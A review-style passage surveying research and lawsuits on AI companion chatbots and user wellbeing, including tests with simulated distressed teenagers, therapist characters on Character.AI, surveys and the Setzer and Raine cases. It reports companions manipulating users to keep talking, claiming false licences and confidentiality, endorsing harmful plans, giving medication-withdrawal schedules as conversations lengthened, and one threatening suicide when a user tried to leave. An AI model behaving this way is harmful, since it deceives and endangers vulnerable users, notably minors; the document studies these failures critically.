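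The average rate also doesn't show how many manipulative replies each user gets, which depends on how often they say goodbye. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and more than half did in the longest ones. Someone who says goodbye every night to an app with the average rate would get about 11 manipulative replies a month, while someone who just closes the app would get none of this kind.

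### Teenagers in distress

Other testers have posed as teenagers in trouble. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

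| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companions | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Showed the highest level of empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The gap in empathy is surprising, because companies advertise companions as warm and caring. The researchers ran only one conversation per situation with each chatbot, and they analyzed all 75 conversations as independent although each chatbot produced three. That makes the results look more precise than they are, but the gaps are so wide that the assistants' advantage is probably real. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18. Only five checked users' ages at all, and the researchers counted typing in a date of birth as a check.

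For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) asked each of ten chatbots to approve six bad ideas from three fictional teenagers. Nomi, a companion app, endorsed five of the six, and Replika endorsed three. One Character.AI therapist character endorsed one idea and another endorsed three, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements out of 60, but the counts in both of the paper's tables add up to 20.

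All ten chatbots opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three also supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", apparently without detecting the reference to suicide. Filters that react to words such as "cocaine" or "knife" would miss both of the girl's plans. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers, praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a position, so the overall figure of one in three is not an estimate of how often they give bad advice.

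Non-profit groups have run broader tests, though they report fewer numbers. Common Sense Media tested companions for *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, which studies technology and mental health. Testers easily got around age limits on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice. Some companions claimed to be real and conscious. Common Sense Media rated such products "Unacceptable" for minors. Its announcement gave no failure rates, and the group was campaigning for laws on companions at the time. The findings are good evidence that these failures could happen but weaker evidence of how common they were.

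Neither Nomi nor Character.AI responded to the results, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025), though the article quotes a Nomi representative condemning "inappropriate usage" and saying the company was strengthening its defences against misuse. That puts much of the blame on users, but Clark's teenagers were using the companions as intended, by asking for support.

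Later tests found similar problems elsewhere. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes sexual exploitation, manipulation and violence on Character.AI accounts registered to children. The group published it two months before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026, Common Sense Media reported that the companion characters in xAI's Grok engaged in erotic role-play with teenage test accounts. Common Sense Media also used teenage accounts to test four general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that they had improved at suicide prevention but missed signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

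In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research for Crisis Text Line, an American crisis service. They concluded that companions do worse than general-purpose assistants, though they relied partly on the tests described here. They also found that most researchers send a single invented message and score the reply, while real teenagers often hint at danger over many messages. None of the studies they reviewed examined real conversations between young people and chatbots or followed what happened to the young people afterwards.

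A chatbot that scores well may still not help. Researchers usually give a chatbot credit for referring someone to a crisis line. But Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling the line the chatbot suggested.

### Characters that claim to be therapists

Two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested much longer conversations. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) examined four popular therapist characters and one psychiatrist character on Character.AI, each with between 1.3 million and 7.3 million recorded interactions. One researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character while playing an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant and distrusted their psychiatrist.

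The researcher asked all five characters whether they would share what they had heard, and each promised confidentiality. Character.AI's terms, however, let the company distribute and commercialise what users write.

Two of the characters also eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the medication. The psychiatrist character still encouraged the user to talk to their own psychiatrist at about the 90th message, but by about the 150th it was offering to plan the withdrawal itself. That character would have passed if the researcher had stopped after 50 messages.

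Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, a problem that OpenAI has acknowledged in its own products. One therapist character's replies were more erratic. The character praised the user's decision to stop the drug at about the 64th message, advised tapering under a doctor's guidance at the 68th and gave a dosage schedule at about the 97th. It later suggested that the user "forget the professional advice for a moment". Because the test used only one conversation per character and the user kept returning to the subject, it cannot separate the effect of length from that of persistence or chance.

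After the conversations, Character.AI also sent the researcher emails announcing a new message from the "therapist". The researcher had to return to the site to read it in full.

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked for an investigation into "therapy bots" on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that falsely claimed to be licensed and confidential. A Pennsylvania state investigator later opened a Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. The state alleges that one of them, called Emilie, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. It also alleges that Emilie had more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April 2026, according to the law firm Dechert.

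Michigan Public (2026) reported that Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but told NPR that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. Hengesbach and Winters found such warnings. A notice that the therapist was not a licensed professional disappeared once the conversation began, while a reminder to treat everything as fiction stayed below the text box. Yet one character's description called it "a licensed therapist". A user who knows that the therapist is invented may still believe the promise of confidentiality, because it concerns what happens to their real messages.

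### Benchmarks of companionship behaviour

Posing as a user is slow, and no two conversations are alike. A benchmark makes it easier to compare models and repeat the test, because researchers can put the same fixed set of prompts to any model. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one for companionship in *INTIMA*. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI and identified 32 themes, such as loneliness, giving the chatbot a name and preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote prompts in the style of such users. The team discarded some poor ones and kept 368, which covered 31 of the themes.

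Kaffee and colleagues tested the general-purpose models Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They used another model, Qwen-3, to score each reply for behaviour that reinforces companionship or sets boundaries. Reinforcing behaviour includes flattery, claims to human feelings, encouragement to keep talking and presenting the AI as better than people. Boundary-setting includes recommending human contact and refusing to play a human role. Reinforcing behaviour was more common than boundary-setting in all four models, most of all in Gemma-3 and least in Phi-4. Few replies presented the AI as better than people.

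Of the models tested, Claude was the most likely to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they described grief or loneliness. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. That fits Claude's results better than those of o3-mini, which set more boundaries with vulnerable users. A reinforcing reply is also not necessarily a fault. The scoring counts some follow-up questions as a way to retain users, but asking a grieving person how they are coping may be kind.

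*INTIMA* measures one reply at a time from models without a companion app's persona or memory, so its scores cannot be applied to Replika or Character.AI. Different scorers may also judge the same reply differently, so later researchers have used more than one. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters, used three AI judges to apply the *INTIMA* categories to each reply. All three disagreed in only about 1.6% of judgements. Using three judges makes the scores less dependent on one model's quirks, although all three may make the same mistakes about what a lonely person needs to hear.

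## What surveys, chat records and interviews have found

Surveys, chat records and interviews cover people who chose a companion for their own reasons and may have used it for years, which most trials and tests of live apps do not. But because these people chose to use one, it is hard to separate the companion's effects from everything else in their lives.

### What people use Character.AI for

One of the largest studies of companion-app users comes from Stanford University. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The paper reports that 237 participants also donated their chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.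 Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gives 244 donors.

Only 11.8% of users chose companionship when asked for their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship themselves. In the donated chats, 80.3% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, and 68.0% involved romantic role-play. Part of the gap arises because the question allowed only one answer, so someone who opens the app for fun and ends up confiding in a character would count as an entertainment user.

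The chat figures are less certain than they look, because language models sorted the conversations and much of what people write on Character.AI is fiction. A model may count a scene of a knight comforting a wounded friend as emotional support. Two of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that only 47.8% of the donors who had not named companionship as their main use did. Both can be true only if about 86% of donors had named it, which is unlikely when 11.8% of the whole sample did. Companionship is clearly more common on Character.AI than the 11.8% implies, but how much more is uncertain.

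### Companionship, heavy use and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used it just as intensely, with an uncertainty range of 0.25 to 0.70. In the same statistical model, single people scored 0.47 points lower than people with partners. The paper describes its coefficients as standardised, but the model's baseline score of 4.57 implies that well-being was left in the questionnaire's original points. The model explained about 14% of the variation in well-being.

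Intense use, meaning that chatbots were a regular and valued part of someone's day, went with higher well-being overall. The team then tested whether this differed for people who came for companionship:

well-being = 4.57 + 0.30 I − 0.40 C − 0.31 (I × C) + adjustments for age, gender and so on

I is the intensity of use, in standard deviations from the average. C is 1 for people who named companionship as their main use and 0 for everyone else. Each extra standard deviation of intensity goes with 0.30 more points of well-being when C is 0, but with almost no change (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01) when C is 1. Heavy companionship users therefore had about the same well-being as light ones. Because well-being rose with intensity only among other users, the gap between the groups widened from 0.40 points at average intensity to 0.71 at one standard deviation above it.

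Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, each standard deviation of extra self-disclosure went with well-being about 0.30 points lower, while among other users it went with slightly higher well-being. Distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations in which people disclosed most, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%, so these people may already have had a great deal to confide. The results for intensity and self-disclosure both rest on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main use. Neither result appeared when researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions instead.

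Zhang and colleagues' model associates more intense chatbot use with higher well-being, especially among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. It estimates that each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.36 more points of well-being for someone whose offline network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 more points for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, but the heavier users among them were better off, contrary to Stanford HAI's account that intense use went with poor well-being in this group. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between the two estimates as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. It would also fit the view that chatbots most help people who have few friends.

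People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main use, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation in network size. But the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about equally strong regardless of network size.

### Three explanations for one correlation

The Stanford correlations have the same three possible explanations as Gallup's finding on lonely young people. Companion use may lower well-being, low well-being may lead people to use companions (reverse causation), or something else, such as depression or a divorce, may cause both.

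A survey conducted at a single point in time cannot show which of these explanations is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship and to use chatbots heavily. But Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, made a causal claim that the survey does not support when she told Stanford HAI that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

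Differences between users may explain much of the pattern. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress), the size of people's social networks and problematic use predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. Heavy use could still make some people lonely by becoming problematic. That loneliness would appear in the model as an effect of problematic use, not of the amount of use.

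### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can do better by questioning the same people several times, because a cause has to come before its effect. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates two equations:

later use = a × earlier use + b × earlier loneliness

later loneliness = c × earlier loneliness + d × earlier use

b will be positive if lonely people turn to chatbots, and d will be positive if chatbots make people lonelier. Both can be true at once, and a person's loneliness and chatbot use could then increase each other.

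*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports some evidence of such a cycle. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

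Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. That result relied on a single question about isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. The evidence that low connection leads to chatbot use is therefore more consistent than the evidence of harm, which depends on how loneliness is measured. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

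They also asked about major events such as a move, a breakup or the birth of a child. Social chatbot use did not tend to increase after any of these, which is evidence against one obvious third factor. But a depression that deepens slowly over a year would not be recorded as an event.

The Stanford team's follow-up of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions*, has a more worrying subtitle than its results justify. How intensely people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The team instead found an indirect link. People who used Character.AI heavily at first tended to be heavy users a year later, heavy users at that point spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The last two steps have standardised coefficients of −0.17 and 0.14, and multiplying them gives the size of the indirect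 link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This association is very small. The team also measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so reverse causation is again possible. The same results would appear if people became unhappy first, then withdrew from friends and filled the time with a chatbot.

In the follow-up a year later, people who had used Character.AI intensely at first used it more for companionship, even after the team accounted for how much they had done so at the start. That fits the theory of path dependence, in which people drift into relying on a chatbot they first used for something else. But 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using it altogether, and those who had come for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. If companionship on Character.AI usually led to emotional dependence, they would probably have stopped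 less often. However, the heaviest users were less likely to answer the second survey, so the study may have missed some of the people who found it hardest to stop.

### Who develops problematic use

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) examines which people have problematic chatbot use, meaning use that they find hard to control and that interferes with other parts of their lives. The study builds on Chandra and colleagues' five-week trial of emotional conversations with ordinary chatbots. A year later, 114 of the trial's 149 participants answered a new survey measuring problematic use.

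Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4. The groups from the original trial did not detectably differ, so five weeks of emotional conversations did not seem to have caused lasting problematic use, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

People's motives predicted their scores better than their personal characteristics did. Those who, a year earlier, had given any social reason for using AI, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher than those who had given none. The difference was similar for people who used AI to escape stress or responsibility. What people used AI for also seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Problematic use correlated at 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and at 0.44 with frequency of use.

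The 0.69 probably overstates the link between motives and problematic use. Suh and colleagues based their measure of problematic use on a scale that includes turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so it partly overlaps with their measure of motives. They also measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had the problem when they stated their motives. Motives may still be a useful warning sign, even if they do not cause the problem.

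Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), while loneliness at the end was correlated with it (0.29). This fits better with problematic use leading to loneliness than with lonely people developing problematic use. But 114 people are too few to be sure, and those who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition.

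### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a quasi-experiment. It compares people on the public forum site Reddit who took up Replika with similar people who did not, without assigning anyone to either group. The researchers searched the main Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", then collected everything each person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

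For comparison, they took people from forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and from forums about films and cute animals. They matched people whose earlier posts were similar in frequency, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The estimate of Replika's effect is then a difference between two differences:

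effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose that signs of loneliness rose from 1.0% to 1.9% of posts among Replika users and from 1.0% to 1.3% in a comparison group. The estimated effect would be 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 percentage points, because subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affected everyone on Reddit.

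The table gives the actual estimates, which appear to be in percentage points of posts.

| Signs in people's posts | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
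| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Distress in Replika users' posts rose relative to all three comparison groups, including people who had taken up other chatbots, so an interest in AI does not explain the increase. Yuan and colleagues also report relative differences of up to 106% for loneliness, which probably look more dramatic because few posts showed loneliness to begin with. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the team considers a good sign.

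Several features of the study's design could explain at least part of the increase. A first post in a Replika forum may come months after someone starts using the app. Because the team collected people's whole Reddit histories, the later year probably includes their posts about Replika, and loneliness is a natural subject in a forum about companions. The study also covers February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play and many users wrote about their distress. Matching people on the previous year's posts cannot rule out a sudden change in their lives. If someone's partner died in March and they joined a Replika forum in April, Replika would appear to have made them lonelier.

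Because the study compared each person with themselves, it makes it less likely that Replika users had always been more distressed. It is weaker evidence that the app itself caused the distress.

### A small group accounts for most emotional use

If a chatbot lowered well-being by one standard deviation in 2% of its users and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, about the size of the indirect link in the Stanford follow-up. It therefore matters how evenly emotional use is spread among users.

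OpenAI can study emotional use of ChatGPT directly because it holds the chat records. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations, focusing on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. They selected anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and a random sample of voice users. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A language model checked each one for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

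About 6,000 of the heavy users spoke mainly English. For most signs, most of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for affection may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness.

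Even among the heaviest voice users, most talked to ChatGPT about neutral or practical matters, so heavy use is not the same as emotional use. A limit on hours would affect many people who use it to practise a language, but would miss someone who confides in it for ten minutes every night.

The team also followed heavy users who had at least 14 days of conversations. Signs of emotional use stayed level or declined in most of them but increased in a small group. This is evidence against the idea that regular users generally become emotionally reliant over time, though some may. OpenAI knew too little about the users' lives to say whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, caused the increases.

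A survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users found only small differences between heavy users and others. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. OpenAI offered the survey on its website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so many heavy voice users may never have seen the survey.

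In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This may be because voice encourages intimacy, or because people who want intimacy choose voice. The randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT found no significant effect of voice, which makes the second explanation more likely.

### Telling reliance apart from harm

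A person who turns to a chatbot for comfort every night may be coping well or badly, and we can't tell which from the number of messages. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore classified emotional overreliance separately from relational harm. Emotional overreliance is behavior, such as finding it hard to end a conversation or leaving important decisions to the chatbot. The resulting relational harm may affect the user's state of mind, a particular relationship such as a marriage, or the user's wider social life.

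The team used chats that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for an earlier study. Of the 303 people in that study, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 130 supplied usable histories. The team removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because they were entirely fiction. Five annotators labelled the remaining 114 transcripts, which came from 110 people.

Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of the messages from people seeking companionship. Signs of harm appeared in 12 of the 114 transcripts (10.5%). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that overreliance does not necessarily lead to harm, and that no single behaviour reliably signals it. The warning signs were combinations of factors, such as a user being distressed, deferring to the chatbot's judgement and having nobody else to ask.

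One sign anywhere in a transcript was enough to count toward the 63.2%, and some transcripts ran to thousands of messages, so the figure is not the share of companion users who are dependent. The 10.5% could be too low, because harm shows up in a chat only if the user mentions it. Someone whose marriage is suffering may not tell the chatbot, or may not have noticed. People who have had a very bad experience may also be less willing to donate their chats.

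### Feeling responsible for a companion

Interviews can explain why someone stays with a chatbot after the relationship has stopped being pleasant. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. They recruited participants on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing to people who had publicly described such relationships. Thirteen participants supplied chat excerpts, so the researchers could read what the companions had written as well as hear users' recollections.

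The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need their care and tried to deepen the relationship. Some began unwanted sexual exchanges or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. De Freitas and colleagues could test such appeals only on people who barely knew the chatbot, whereas these young adults had formed real attachments and their own chat histories contained the appeals to care.

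Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a deceptive design that serves the company at the user's expense. As with the goodbye tactics, though, researchers cannot tell from the chats whether a company asked for the behaviour or the model learned it in training. A company can delete a written instruction, but changing learned behaviour requires retraining or filtering.

Teenagers describe similar feelings of obligation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The researchers started with 895,600 posts in 260 communities and filtered them using keywords and a language model that classified whether a teenager had probably written each one. The model's classifications usually matched the researchers' reference labels, but nobody could check the writers' real ages.

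In the posts, teenagers describe comfort, recognition, and a place to explore identity or rehearse a relationship, but also lost friendships, trouble at school and difficulty stopping. Many knew that the companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. This is a problem for safety measures that depend on reminding users they are talking to a machine, since these teenagers already know that they are.

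Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that three features make the relationship feel mutual. The companion responds to what the teenager writes, its memory gives them a shared past, and its persona makes it seem like a particular person. This would explain why an outage or a lost memory can feel like a rupture in a friendship. The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the keywords favoured posts about attachment, distress and attempts to quit, which casual users have little reason to write.

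### Users who report lasting benefit

Many long-term users are glad to have their companions. In a post paraphrased by Yuan and colleagues, a person who had talked with a Replika called Angel for a year considered her a close friend and a wonderful presence. The team also interviewed 18 American users, recruited mainly from Reddit and Facebook groups about companions. Several valued having somewhere to talk at any hour without being judged, and some said that practising with a chatbot had made them more confident with people. One who had lost a partner created a girlfriend on Character.AI, modelled on a celebrity, whose optimism reminded the user of the partner.

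Some of the same people worried about relying on their companions too much or withdrawing from others. Yuan and colleagues found that both the benefits and the risks grew as the relationship deepened. Early on, users mostly enjoyed having a safe place to talk. Those with the strongest bonds got the most comfort and were also the most afraid of losing it. A single rating of whether a companion is good or bad for someone would not show that the benefits and risks grow together.

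Benefit also seems to depend on the person. Liu and colleagues sorted their 404 respondents into seven profiles and found that some users had gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. The type of product may be a poor predictor of who benefits and who is at risk. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which combined a survey with interviews of 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users, found a surprising overlap between the two groups in personality and mental health.

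People who credit a companion app with helping them, or blame it for a bad year, can be sincere and still mistaken about the cause. A widower who feels better a year after downloading Replika might have felt better anyway, because grief often eases with time. People who left because the app disappointed them and people who stopped needing it could say the most about lasting effects, but they are missing from companion forums.

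## What case reports and lawsuits show

When someone dies or falls seriously ill after months of talking to a chatbot, a lawsuit or clinical report can reconstruct events in more detail than any survey. If the chat records survive, they can establish that the chatbot failed and how, for example by agreeing with a delusion. They can't show whether the person would have been well without the chatbot or how common such cases are.

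The documents in a lawsuit differ in how much they prove. Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from complaints, which lawyers write to persuade. Chat logs and a company's own statements are firmer evidence, though lawyers choose which parts to quote. An early ruling usually decides a point of law, not what happened, and a settlement ends the dispute without deciding either.

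### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Setzer began using the app shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and Garcia says in the suit that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones* became sexual.

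The central claim in Garcia's complaint is that the company designed the app to manipulate users like her son, with characters that passed for real people and even lovers. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to the app's memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

In published excerpts from the chats, the character urged Setzer not to hurt himself when he mentioned suicide openly, but replied with affection when he later alluded to it. In Clark's tests with fictional teenagers, run after Setzer's death, several chatbots missed the same kind of allusion.

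The order of events fits the claim that the app caused his decline, but it also fits the possibility that he was becoming depressed for other reasons and withdrew into the app. The chat records alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech, and is the app a product?

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI had harmed Setzer.

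The company mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the suit. It cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. It also compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025). Courts have protected both. Conway replied that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

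Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, though some accounts overstate her decision. She said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by Middle Tennessee State University. She also allowed the company to argue on behalf of its users, who may have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Courthouse News nonetheless reported her as saying that language models are not speech, and the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title.

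On the second question, Conway held that Character.AI is a product when a claim concerns defects in the app, but not when it concerns "ideas or expressions within the app". Under that test, a missing age check is a defect and a character's opinion is expression. A character's declaration of love is harder to classify because the words are expression, but training a model to produce them, or showing them to a 14-year-old, is a design choice.

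According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), Conway allowed claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and all claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. The emotional-distress claim failed because none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough to meet the legal standard.

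The free-speech group FIRE thought the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* had given the First Amendment only a cursory look. It argues that people use AI to create expression as they use any other tool, and that a higher court should have ruled on the question at once. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on it.

### The settlement

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. In one, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits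 over teen suicides*).

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls the settlement a landmark, but a settlement sets no legal precedent. Companies settle cases they expect to lose, but they also settle weak ones because a trial is expensive and a bereaved mother is a sympathetic witness. A trial would also have made internal documents public, perhaps including records of how Character.AI trained its characters and what it knew about how long teenagers used the app.

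Google's part in the case was unusual because it did not run the app. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and left in 2021 after it refused to release their chatbot. In August 2024 Google rehired both men and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The settlement also did not resolve whether these ties make Google responsible for the app's effects.

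### What Character.AI changed for minors

The safety features that Character.AI announced in December 2024 let teenagers keep talking to its characters. On 29 October 2025, the company said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the deadline approached. They could still use the app to make videos and stories. The company also introduced a system to estimate and check users' ages, because teenagers could otherwise avoid the ban by entering a false date of birth.

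These changes do not prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure as proof of an earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from making their products safer. But the ban shows that the company could operate without offering open-ended chat to minors, who by its own account made up less than 10% of its users.

Lawyers for the families had mixed feelings about the ban. They told *Fortune* that they worried about how the company would enforce it and how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent. If these teenagers were as attached as alleged in the lawsuits, the ban itself could harm them.

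### Private suits against OpenAI

The largest group of cases now concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of them together before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By August the judge had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordinating the cases avoids repeated work before trial, but it does not mean the court has accepted the claims.

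The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and then acted as a "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one stepped in. If OpenAI's records confirm that number, it would be stronger evidence than any single exchange, because it would show that the conversations continued even though the software had detected the danger.

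OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it said that Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its protections. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help and still do harm in other conversations.

### Attachment and advice

Some suits against OpenAI are mainly about attachment, while others don't depend on the user's feelings for ChatGPT. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man called the chatbot his "bestie" and received replies saying it would be with him "forever and always". The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and isolate him from friends and family. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents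 whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Someone could get equally bad advice from a search engine or a careless website without feeling any attachment to it.

The table sorts the main allegations, none of which it treats as proven.

| Case | Design for attachment | Dangerous advice or replies |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Character.AI) | Characters posed as real people and lovers | Sexual conversations with a minor |
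| Texas 17-year-old (Character.AI) | Not the main allegation | Encouraged self-harm and violence towards parents |
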